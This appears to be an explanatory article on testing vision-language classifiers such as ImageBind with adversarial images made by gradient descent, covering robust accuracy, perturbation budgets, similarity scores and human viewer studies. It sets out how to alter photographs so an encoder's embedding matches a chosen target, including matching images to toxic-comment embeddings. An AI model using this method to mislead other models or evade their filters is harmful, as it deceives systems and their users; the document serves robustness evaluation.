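# Testing a vision-language classifier with images altered by gradient descent

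## The classifier and its fixed test set

A vision-language classifier labels a picture by comparing it with written class names. It converts the picture and each class name into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings, and picks the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Users can change the labels by typing different names, without retraining the model. Developers also use this kind of model in image search and in chat systems that accept pictures.

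Researchers usually measure such a model with a fixed benchmark set, a collection of labelled images chosen in advance and given unchanged to every model. A second kind of test starts from the same photographs but uses gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical search that also trains neural networks. The search looks near each photograph for a version that a person cannot tell from the original but that the model labels differently. The two tests can give opposite results. In *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024) ran both on a model named ImageBind, which labelled 99.38% of the ordinary photographs correctly and 0% of the altered ones. Interpreting either figure requires knowing how the classifier chooses a label.

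### Training on captions

ImageBind and many similar models follow the design of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for text. It rescales every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

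Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch the computer works out the similarity of every image with every text, which makes about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. It then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs become more similar and the false ones less so. If *u* stands for an image embedding, *v* for a text embedding, *N* for the number of pairs in the batch and *s* for a scaling factor, training minimises

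$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]
$$

The first term is small when each image matches its own caption much better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when each caption matches its own image much better than the other images. The scaling factor is learned. It started at about 14 in CLIP, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

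This objective only requires the right caption to score higher than the other captions in the batch. It doesn't limit how far an embedding may move when the pixels change slightly. The only augmentation Radford and colleagues applied to CLIP's training images was a random square crop.

### From captions to class names

Zero-shot classification reuses this matching ability for labelling. The "zero" refers to the number of labelled training examples that the model receives for the classes in question. The user writes down the class names *t*₁ to *t*_C, and the text encoder *g* computes an embedding for each. The image encoder *f* computes the embedding of the picture *x*. A function called softmax then converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

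$$
p(t_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,s\,\cos(f(x),\,g(t_k))}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\,s\,\cos(f(x),\,g(t_j))}}
$$

The label is the class name with the highest probability, which is always the one with the highest similarity.

Suppose the picture shows a parachute and the user offers the names "parachute", "church" and "tench" (a freshwater fish). The similarities below are invented, but the scaling factor of 100 comes from the example code in *OpenCLIP*, the documentation of an open-source version of CLIP.

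| Class name | Similarity | Similarity × 100 | Probability with the factor | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parachute | 0.31 | 31 | 99.987% | 35.8% |
| church | 0.22 | 22 | 0.012% | 32.7% |
| tench | 0.18 | 18 | 0.0002% | 31.5% |

Both columns of probabilities give the label "parachute". The scaling factor doesn't affect accuracy, but it determines how confident the classifier appears. With a factor of 100, modest differences in similarity produce near-certainty, so the classifier can be very confident in a wrong label without an extreme embedding. If a change to the picture raised its similarity with "church" from 0.22 to 0.32 and left the other two similarities the same, the label would become "church", with a probability of 73%. At 0.36, the probability would be 99.3%.

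Salman and colleagues write the softmax for ImageBind without the scaling factor, as a plain dot product of the image and text embeddings. With embeddings of length 1 and ten classes, that formula could never give a probability above about 45%, but they report values very close to 1. These values are possible because in *imagebind model*, a third-party copy of ImageBind's program, the text branch rescales its embedding to length 1 and then multiplies it by a learned factor. The text embedding in the formula therefore already includes the scaling.

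The wording of the class names also matters. A single word can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, has two classes named "crane", one for the machine and one for the bird. Captions on the web are also rarely single words. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and that averaging the text embeddings over 80 different templates added another 3.5. Reports of a score should therefore include the exact text used, since changing the template slightly changes the classifier.

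Softmax divides all the probability among the names on the list, with no option for "none of these", so a photograph of a zebra would also be classified as a parachute, a church or a tench. The picture affects the result only through its embedding, so two pictures with the same embedding receive the same probabilities, whatever they show. Once the class names are fixed, their embeddings are constants, and Radford and colleagues point out that the last step is then an ordinary linear classifier acting on the image embedding.

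### ImageBind and newer encoders

Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) built ImageBind at Meta to place six kinds of data in one embedding space: images, text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Labelling photographs uses only the image and text encoders, which they took from OpenCLIP and kept frozen while they trained the encoders for the other data types. They note that ImageBind's results on images therefore match OpenCLIP's. A test of ImageBind on photographs is thus in effect a test of an OpenCLIP model.

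OpenCLIP models are trained with CLIP's method on public data. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) describes models trained on up to two billion image-text pairs from the LAION dataset. In *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*, Beaumont (2022) reported a zero-shot accuracy of 78.0% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet for the version with the ViT-H/14 image encoder. ImageBind scores 77.7% on the same task.

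"ViT" stands for Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. The H version has 630 million parameters and uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels. ImageBind takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and returns an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The input has 147 times as many numbers as the output, so many different images must share an embedding. Salman and colleagues cropped larger photographs to the central 224 by 224 pixels before passing them to the model.

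This encoder is old by the standards of 2026. In February 2025 Google DeepMind released SigLIP 2, a family of models whose image encoders range from 86 million to 1 billion parameters. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* a zero-shot accuracy of up to 85.0% on ImageNet, against 75.5% for one of the larger original CLIP models. SigLIP 2 is trained to decide separately whether each combination of image and text matches, rather than to pick the right caption out of a batch as CLIP does. Its training also includes captioning and other tasks. It still labels a picture by comparing it with the class names.

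Two months later Meta released a model with 2 billion parameters that keeps CLIP's contrastive objective. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) state in *Perception Encoder* that it outperforms SigLIP 2 on zero-shot image tasks. The weights of both models are public, so testers can compute exactly how the output responds to each pixel (white-box access). The same tests can therefore be run on these models, but a result for ImageBind does not establish how they would perform.

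### The score on Imagenette

The photographs in the running case come from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet that the organisation fast.ai put together so that developers could try out ideas quickly. It has ten classes: tench, English springer (a breed of dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. According to Ultralytics' *ImageNette Dataset*, it contains 9,469 training images and 3,925 validation images, 13,394 in all. Salman and colleagues used both parts, which is legitimate here because they did not train the model on either. ImageBind mislabelled 83 of the images:

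$$
1 - \frac{83}{13{,}394} = 0.9938
$$

Like any score on a finite sample, this one has a sampling error. If each image is an independent draw from some larger pool of similar photographs, the standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* images is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9938 \times 0.0062}{13{,}394}} \approx 0.00068
$$

or 0.068 percentage points. The conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is about 0.13 points, so the accuracy on the whole pool plausibly lies between 99.25% and 99.51%. With the validation images alone and the same error rate, the margin would have been about 0.25 points.

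This measurement is precise by the usual standards of machine learning, but only for new photographs collected in the same way, for the same ten classes. The classes matter because fast.ai chose them to be easy to tell apart. When Salman and colleagues used a set that combined these ten classes with ten breeds of dog, the same model's accuracy fell to 75.37%. The sampling error doesn't account for such a drop, because it measures only the chance variation between samples from the same pool of photographs.

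Accuracy on a random test sample does not measure how the model performs on images that someone has picked because the model gets them wrong. If one natural photograph in a billion had a pattern of pixel values that misled the classifier, a random sample of 13,394 photographs would contain such an image with a probability of about 1 in 75,000. The measured accuracy would almost certainly be the same as if the pattern did not exist. But there could be a misleading image within a tiny distance of every photograph in the sample. Random sampling almost never finds such images, but a search that uses the model's gradients might.

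### Accuracy under a search

The altered-image test measures how many of the test photographs keep the correct label under every small change to their pixels. This is stricter than measuring how often the model correctly labels unaltered photographs like these. The tester first sets a perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows, stated in a named measure of distance. A photograph counts as a success only if the model correctly labels every image within the budget. A single mislabelled image makes it a failure, even if the model correctly labels the original photograph and nearly all the other images within the budget.

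Such an exception is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Salman and colleagues distinguish their method from adversarial attacks, arguing that it steers the embedding towards a chosen target and does not exploit any particular classifier. But they accept that it can produce effective adversarial examples, and its mislabelled images fit the definition given here.

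Robust accuracy is the share of test images that keep the right label under every allowed change. For *n* photographs *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ, a budget ε and a change δ to the pixels, it is

$$
R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \text{label}(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon\,\}
$$

where the double bars stand for the chosen measure of distance and # counts the photographs that meet the condition. With a budget of zero this is the ordinary accuracy. As the budget grows, robust accuracy can only fall or stay level, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

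Papers on encoders also use "robustness" in a looser sense. Bolya and colleagues report an average "robustness" of 86.6 for Perception Encoder, which is its ordinary accuracy averaged over several fixed benchmark sets, including one called ImageNet Adversarial. The calculation involves no search for errors near each image, so it does not estimate *R*(ε) for any budget above zero.

No one can try every allowed change to 150,528 numbers, so a tester runs a search for changes that cause errors and counts the photographs for which it finds none. Each error found is conclusive, because anyone can check the label the classifier gives the altered image. Failing to find an error proves much less, because a better search might have found one. The share of photographs with no error found is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

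## Deciding how far an image may be changed

An altered image counts against a classifier only if it still belongs to its original class. Without a limit on the changes, gradient descent could turn an image of a parachute into one of a church, and "church" would then be the right label. Testers try to prevent this with a perturbation budget, which limits the distance between the original and altered images. No formula can determine whether a person would still see a parachute, so testers assume that a short distance leaves the class unchanged.

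Testers often also make the stronger claim that people cannot tell the altered image from the original, which needs separate evidence. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for studies with human viewers, sets a separate condition for each claim. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, and their average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a set tolerance of the rating for unaltered images. A photograph with visible grain can meet the first condition and fail the second. Meeting the first is enough to show that a classifier has made an error, although people disagree about whether such tiny changes are a realistic threat. Salman and colleagues call their altered images visually indistinguishable from the originals, a claim that requires meeting both conditions.

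### Limits on the pixels

Ordinary image files store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on this scale is a grey level. Most programs divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1 and a grey level is about 0.0039. If δ is the list of changes to the *m* colour values, the two usual budgets limit one of these quantities:

$$
\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i^2}
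$$

L∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. A limit of 4/255 lets every value change at once, each by at most 4 grey levels up or down. L2 is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. It combines all the changes into one total, so the search can make a few large changes or many small ones within the same limit.

Neither distance accounts for what the pixels show. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly shifting or rotating a picture produces a large distance, though people hardly notice the change. Some conspicuous changes produce a small distance. Both distances also weight every pixel equally, while people rely more on edges and the salient parts of a scene.

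*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) found that viewers' reactions to large changes depended on the kind of change. Relaxing the limit on a standard pixel-by-pixel attack lowered viewers' average preference for the altered images from 0.497 to 0.332. For an attack that smoothly recoloured parts of the picture, relaxing the limit lowered the preference only from 0.476 to 0.437, which was not a significant drop.

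Pixel distances remain common mainly because they are easy to compute and enforce. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel distances, half of them because other papers had. A tester can still use a pixel budget to set a precise limit on the search, but needs other evidence that images within that limit still belong to their original class.

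### Similarity scores and the 47 dB conversion

Papers often describe the finished images with similarity scores. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), given in decibels (dB), where a higher number means a smaller change. It depends on the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the Euclidean distance divided by the square root of the number of colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1,

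$$
\text{RMS}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{m}} \qquad\qquad \text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{RMS}}
$$

For images of one size, PSNR is therefore the Euclidean distance in other units, and it has the same blind spots. A PSNR of 47 dB converts as follows:

$$
\text{RMS}=10^{-47/20}\approx 0.00447\approx\frac{1.14}{255} \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\approx\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.00447\approx 1.73
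$$

The RMS change is thus about 1.1 grey levels. This is well below a budget of 4/255, but the largest change could still exceed it.

| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | Largest change (grey levels) | RMS change (grey levels) | Euclidean distance (0 to 1 scale) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 1 level | 1 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 48.1 dB |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 255 | 1.14 | 1.73 | 47.0 dB |
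| Every colour value moves by 4 levels | 4 | 4.00 | 6.09 | 36.1 dB |
| Every colour value moves by 8 levels | 8 | 8.00 | 12.17 | 30.1 dB |

Results stated in PSNR and results stated against the 4/255 budget are not directly interchangeable. Changing a single pixel from black to white far exceeds the budget but gives a PSNR of 47 dB, while an image within the budget can have a PSNR as low as 36 dB.

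The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images, and its average over the patches equals 1 for identical images. For patches *x* and *y* with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ with two subscripts, it is

$$
\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}
$$

The small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat patches. On the 0 to 255 scale, *c*₂ is usually 58.5. With that value, random noise with an RMS of 1.14 levels lowers the score of a perfectly flat patch, such as clear sky, to about 0.978. In a patch whose brightness already varies by about 20 levels, the same noise lowers the score only to 0.998. SSIM therefore penalises noise more in smooth areas, where people see it more easily, than in busy ones.

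SSIM does less well with colour. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a method that protects photographs by altering them, mostly in their colours, and argues that PSNR and SSIM penalise such changes even where people hardly notice them. In its comparison of six methods, its own came last on SSIM but third on another score, LPIPS. The explanation favours the researchers' own method, but the two scores clearly ranked that method differently.

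LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds the original and altered images to a trained neural network and measures how far the network's internal responses differ. Identical images score 0, and less similar images score higher. *Adversarial Embedding* (2019), a paper on hiding messages in pictures, reports an average SSIM loss of 8.98% and an LPIPS loss of 0.29% for one set of altered images. The two measures use different scales, so a tester cannot convert a threshold on one into a threshold on the other.

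The evidence that LPIPS matches human judgement is mixed. In the viewer study of *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS built on the AlexNet network had a correlation of 0.94 with people's perception of altered images and did better than Euclidean distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* found in a behavioural study that pixel distances, SSIM and a distance between deep-network embeddings all failed to fit human perception. That study concentrated on small changes, whereas the 2020 study covered several kinds of attack at three strengths each. A score may rank those attacks correctly without predicting whether anyone will notice a slight change. LPIPS is also computed by a neural network, so a gradient search could in principle find images that it wrongly rates as similar.

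### Rounding to whole grey levels

Gradient descent changes colour values by fractions of a grey level, producing values such as 131.37 that an ordinary image file with 8 bits per colour value can't store. Saving the image rounds each value to the nearest whole level, so any value changed by less than half a level returns to its starting point. If the changes follow a bell curve with an RMS of 1.14 levels, rounding undoes about a third of them.

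Rounding the pixel values to whole numbers can change the label. An error that occurs only with fractional values does not show that the classifier would mislabel any picture a person could save, send or look at. The tester should therefore limit the values to the range from 0 to 255 and round them before computing the label and the distance. If cropping and resizing have left fractions in the original, the tester should round it too, before the search starts. With a whole-number original, rounding cannot push an image over a budget of 4/255 per pixel value, because a change of at most 4 levels still rounds to at most 4. Rounding can push an image over a Euclidean budget, because a change of 0.6 becomes a change of 1.

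Screens also lose differences smaller than one grey level. For this reason, *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), which tested programs that locate people's joints in pictures, left budgets below one grey level out of its viewer study. Salman and colleagues do not mention rounding, but they found that their altered images kept the wrong label under random noise stronger than a rounding error, so rounding alone would probably not have restored the right labels.

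### The size of the changes in the ImageBind test

Salman and colleagues set no budget in advance. Their search aimed only to match the target embedding, and they measured the change afterwards. They report averages over 1,000 randomly chosen examples from each of three datasets:

| Photographs | Mean PSNR | Mean SSIM | RMS change at that PSNR | Euclidean distance at that PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
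| ImageNet | 47 dB | 0.982 | 1.14 levels | 1.73 |
| MS-COCO | 46 dB | 0.980 | 1.28 levels | 1.94 |
| Open Images | 49 dB | 0.985 | 0.90 levels | 1.38 |

The last two columns are conversions for images of 224 by 224 pixels. These changes are small. For a budget of 8/255, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean SSIM of 0.892 and a mean LPIPS of 0.067. That LPIPS is between the 0.006 of a near-lossless JPEG copy and the 0.074 of an image cropped by two pixels and then resized. The paper does not claim that the changes are invisible, because a close look reveals them in a minority of its images.

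Averages can hide much larger changes in individual images. Two images at 37 dB and 57 dB have a mean PSNR of 47 dB, but the RMS change in the first is 3.6 grey levels. The full test on Imagenette produced nine altered versions of each of 13,394 photographs, or 120,546 images. For all of these, Salman and colleagues say only that the average pixel difference remained small. In the example they plot, it stays below 0.03, on a scale they do not state. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, 0.03 is 7.7 grey levels, and an image with that average difference would have a PSNR of at most 30.5 dB. The mean of 47 dB implies that typical images change far less than this, but it doesn't show how much the worst ones change.

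The missing budget also makes the 0% score harder to interpret, because the published averages do not show how many photographs had a mislabelled version that the search found within, say, 4/255 of the original. The distance for each altered image would show this.

*Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024), a companion paper by three of the same researchers, gives more figures, but they conflict. The researchers altered photographs until their embeddings matched those of toxic comments one to three tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word.

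| Length of the comment | Mean Euclidean distance | PSNR at that distance | Mean largest change | Largest change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.98 | 52 dB | 0.09 | 23 |
| 2 tokens | 0.83 | 53 dB | 0.07 | 18 |
| 3 tokens | 0.47 | 58 dB | 0.03 | 8 |

The PSNR and grey-level columns are conversions that assume a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the mean largest change exceeds 4/255 (about 0.016) for all three comment lengths, and it exceeds 16/255 for one-token and two-token comments. Typical images in this study would therefore fail a test that limits the largest change to 4/255, even though their Euclidean distances are small.

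The Euclidean distances also disagree with the paper's PSNR values, which are averages over 800 examples per dataset and range from 43 to 47 dB. For ImageNet photographs matched to these same short comments, the mean PSNR is 43 dB, which corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 2.75, nearly three times the largest mean in the table. Averaging cannot explain the gap, because a mean PSNR is never lower than the PSNR computed from the mean distance of the same images. Rounding cannot explain it either, because even moving every value half a level in the worst direction would lower 52 dB only to about 47 dB.

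Salman and colleagues also report that 4,500 pixels changed by more than 0.03. Of these, 795 changed by more than 0.05, 90 by more than 0.08, 25 by more than 0.1 and one by more than 0.2. If these counts describe a single image, its Euclidean distance is at least 2.4 and its PSNR at most 44 dB, which fits the PSNR of 43 dB but contradicts the Euclidean distance of 0.98. But that image may not be typical, since its largest change is more than twice the highest average in the table. The Euclidean figures may also come from other images or use another pixel scale. Until someone recomputes them, the PSNR of 43 dB is the safer description of how much the images changed.

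### What people notice

Neither paper reports a study with human viewers. The claim that the images look the same is based on similarity scores, the researchers' own inspection and printed examples. These examples include maps of the pixel differences, which the researchers had to magnify 25 or 100 times to make visible. Studies of other altered images give some idea of what viewers would have seen.

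People can still recognize what a picture shows after fairly large changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that people made relatively few errors classifying single altered images, even with a budget of 16 grey levels. At 32 levels, viewers with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs misclassified 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the control images, which carried the same pattern of changes upside down. Changes with an RMS of one or two levels are therefore very unlikely to have made a human viewer see a parachute as something else.

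Whether people notice a change is harder to measure, because the result depends on the task. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the altered version on the right. The viewers rated the difference as imperceptible (1), perceptible but not annoying (2) or annoying (3). The average rating stayed below 2 for budgets from 1 to 8 grey levels and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32. Even when the average was below 2, many viewers may have seen a difference.

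*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which viewers labelled a mix of 25 altered and 25 clean images. They labelled 42% of the altered images as altered at a budget of 16 grey levels and 27.4% at a budget of 8. These percentages mean little without the share of clean images that viewers also called altered. If that share were 27% at the smaller budget, the viewers would have been guessing. Their accuracy on clean images was lower at that budget, which suggests that they found the task harder.

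The same researchers then compared four attacks, all with an L∞ budget of 16 levels. Ten participants saw 40 altered images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% from each of two others. Because participants had to pick half of the images, these figures rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice the alterations. They show that changes within the same budget can differ greatly in visibility.

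Larger studies also contradict some claims that the changes are invisible. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that set no limit on how far pixels may change. Three of them change colours and three use image-generating models. In tests with 346 participants, none of the six produced imperceptible changes. Several of the papers that introduced these attacks had relied on automated scores, which Fazlija and colleagues consider poor predictors of human perception.

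People can also respond to changes too small to alter the class they see. Veerabadran and colleagues ran three experiments with 389, 396 and 389 online participants, who saw two versions of one photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the researchers had altered one version to look more like a cat to neural networks and the other to look more like a truck. Participants had to choose which version looked more like a cat, or which looked more like a truck, even when the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. With a budget of 2 grey levels, they made the choice that the alteration favoured in 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the images made that choice in 85.3% of trials. The human effect was statistically reliable and grew with the budget.

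Other researchers doubt that people and networks respond alike. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that human agreement with networks' labels was weak and varied between participants and images. It dropped to near chance once they controlled for details such as the answer choices. Their experiments asked whether people would give an altered image the network's label, which is more demanding than asking which of two near-identical pictures looks slightly more like a cat. For testing a classifier, both results support the same conclusion, that small changes that reverse a network's label influence people slightly at most.

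### Choices to make before the search

A tester who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose one that produces almost any score. The following choices should therefore be in writing before the search begins:

1. The measure, the limit and the scale, for example "L∞ of at most 4/255 on values from 0 to 1". The distance should apply to the cropped image before the program shifts and rescales the colours for the model, because that step changes the size of every difference.
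2. The full set of budgets, if there are several. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* used 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. The human studies support all four as limits that preserve the class, but a claim of invisibility is doubtful at 8 and weak at 16.
3. The final check. The tester rounds the altered image, saves it in a format that loses no information, such as PNG, reloads it, and computes the label and the distance from the reloaded file.
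4. The treatment of photographs that the classifier already mislabels, such as ImageBind's 83. Robust accuracy includes them as failures, but a success rate for the search should leave them out, since the search did not cause those errors.
5. The similarity scores to report, with the worst values and the spread as well as the mean.
6. The viewer study. To check the class, viewers label altered and unaltered images in random order. To support a claim of invisibility, they rate how modified each image looks, and the tester fixes in advance how small the difference in average ratings must be. Fazlija and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.2 points and screen participants for colour blindness, understanding of the task and attention. The study also needs enough participants to establish that the difference lies within the tolerance, because a small study that finds no significant difference may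 simply have missed one.

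## Producing the altered images by gradient descent

Salman and colleagues make their altered images by embedding matching. Gradient descent changes a photograph's pixels little by little until the image encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a chosen target, such as a photograph of another class. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in training. Because the picture affects the label only through its embedding, the altered photograph usually gets the target's label.

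### One search from start to finish

The tester first chooses a start image *x*₀ and a target embedding *z*. To get a target for a whole class, Salman and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all its images and used the embedding of the image closest to that average. The average itself may not be the embedding of any image. If the embeddings have length 1 and point in different directions, their average is shorter than 1, so no image could match it exactly.

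The loss is half the squared distance between the current embedding and the target:

$$
L(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x)-z\rVert^2
$$

When both embeddings have length 1, this equals 1 minus their cosine similarity, so a perfect match has a loss of 0 and a perpendicular pair has a loss of 1. The search starts from *x*₀ and repeats five steps:

1. The encoder computes the embedding of the current image, and the program computes the loss.
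2. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which states how fast the loss would rise if each of the 150,528 colour values went up a little. Standard software such as PyTorch does this automatically.
3. The program multiplies the gradient by a step size η and subtracts the result from the colour values.
4. It clips the colour values, setting any below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, so that the result is still a valid image.
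5. It compares the new cosine similarity with a threshold that the tester has chosen, and stops when the image reaches the threshold or the allowed number of steps runs out.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one update:

$$
x \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x-\eta\,\nabla L(x)\big)
$$

In the typical run that Salman and colleagues plot, the cosine similarity reached 0.98. For embeddings of length 1, this corresponds to a distance of 0.2 and an angle of about 11.5 degrees, so the match is close but not exact.

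### How the pixels move the embedding

The gradient of this loss is the product of two things, the remaining error and the encoder's sensitivity to each pixel:

$$
\nabla L(x)=J(x)^{T}\,\big(f(x)-z\big) \qquad\qquad J_{ki}(x)=\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}
$$

*J* is the Jacobian, the matrix that shows how much each number in the embedding changes when each colour value changes slightly. For ImageBind it has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 154 million entries. The search doesn't need the whole matrix, because one backward pass through the network gives the product directly. Computing every entry takes 1,024 backward passes, one for each number in the embedding, and a tester needs to do this only to analyse the encoder.

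That analysis usually relies on a singular value decomposition, which splits the Jacobian into 1,024 pairs of directions. Each pair consists of a pattern of pixel changes and the direction in which that pattern moves the embedding. Each pair also has a singular value σ, and changing the image by a small distance *d* along the pixel pattern moves the embedding by σ*d*. When σ is large, even a faint pattern moves the embedding a lot. Pixel changes perpendicular to all 1,024 patterns leave the embedding almost unchanged.

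Salman and colleagues found that a few singular values were much larger than the rest. In the earlier paper *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) measured how fast the embedding changed along different directions. It changed about 100 times as fast along the directions the gradient search took as along random directions, and about 10,000 times as fast as along directions that should leave it unchanged.

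The factor of 100 also suggests that the sensitivity is concentrated in relatively few patterns. If all 1,024 singular values were equal, the search would outpace a random direction by a factor of only about 12, the square root of 150,528 divided by 1,024. If about 15 equally strong patterns accounted for nearly all the sensitivity, the factor would be about 100. This rough estimate helps explain why random pixel changes so rarely have the same effect as those found by a gradient search.

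### A worked example with three pixels

Suppose an image has three pixels and an embedding has two numbers, with

$$
f(x)=(x_1,\;4x_2) \qquad\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&4&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The singular values are 4 for changes to the second pixel and 1 for changes to the first. The third pixel doesn't affect the embedding. For simplicity, this encoder does not rescale its embeddings to length 1.

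The start image is (1, 0, 1), with the embedding (1, 0), and the target embedding is (0, 1). The error is (1, −1), so the loss is ½(1 + 1) = 1. Multiplying the error by the transposed Jacobian gives the gradient (1, −4, 0). With a step size of 0.05, the new pixels are

$$
(1,\,0,\,1)-0.05\times(1,\,-4,\,0)=(0.95,\;0.2,\;1)
$$

The new embedding is (0.95, 0.8), and the loss falls to ½(0.95² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.47. The table shows the following steps of the search, until the cosine similarity passes 0.98.

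| Steps taken | Pixels | Embedding | Loss | Cosine similarity with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.2, 1) | (0.95, 0.8) | 0.471 | 0.644 |
| 2 | (0.903, 0.24, 1) | (0.903, 0.96) | 0.408 | 0.729 |
| 10 | (0.599, 0.25, 1) | (0.599, 1.00) | 0.179 | 0.858 |
| 32 | (0.194, 0.25, 1) | (0.194, 1.00) | 0.019 | 0.982 |

In the first step, the second pixel changes four times as much as the first. Each unit of change in the second pixel also has four times the effect on the embedding, so the embedding's second number changes 16 times as much as its first (0.8 against 0.05). The third pixel never changes because its gradient is always zero.

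Along each singular direction, one step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ησ². With a step size η of 0.05, that factor is 0.2 for the second pixel and 0.95 for the first. The second pixel nearly reaches its final value after two or three steps. The other thirty or so steps are needed for the first pixel, which also has to change more. By the end, the first pixel has changed by 0.81 and the second by 0.25, so most of the visible change comes from the less sensitive direction.

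The same factor determines when the search fails. If ησ² is greater than 2, each step overshoots the target by more than the previous error. Here the largest singular value is 4, so the limit is η = 2/16 = 0.125. With a step size of 0.15 and no clipping, the error in the second number grows from 1 to 1.4 and then to 1.96. Clipping keeps the second pixel in range, but the search still fails because the pixel alternates between 0 and 0.6 forever.

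The example also shows why a search with no limit on the size of the change can still produce small changes. Every gradient is a combination of the sensitive pixel patterns, so the search adds no changes that leave the embedding where it is. If the encoder is linear and clipping changes no pixels, gradient descent converges to the exact match closest to the start image in Euclidean distance. Real encoders are not linear, so for them this is only a tendency. Salman and colleagues mention that quadratic or linear programming could find the best change for a given measure of distance, but they used gradient descent because it worked in every case they tried.

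### Step sizes and numbers of steps

Salman and colleagues report that step sizes from 0.001 to 0.09 all worked, with no noticeable difference in the finished images. Their figures for image targets come from the ImageBind study, and those for text targets come from *Unaligning Everything*, in which they matched photographs to the embeddings of toxic comments.

| Target | Steps at a step size of 0.001 | Steps at a step size of 0.09 | Ratio |
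|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of an image | about 25,000 | about 3,000 | 8 |
| Embedding of a text | about 40,000 | about 8,000 | 5 |

They explain this tolerance by saying that the gradient is insensitive to the step size. This explanation is weak because the gradient at a given image never depends on the step size. The step size determines whether the next step overshoots. The three-pixel example fails at a step size of 0.13 even though its gradient has the same form.

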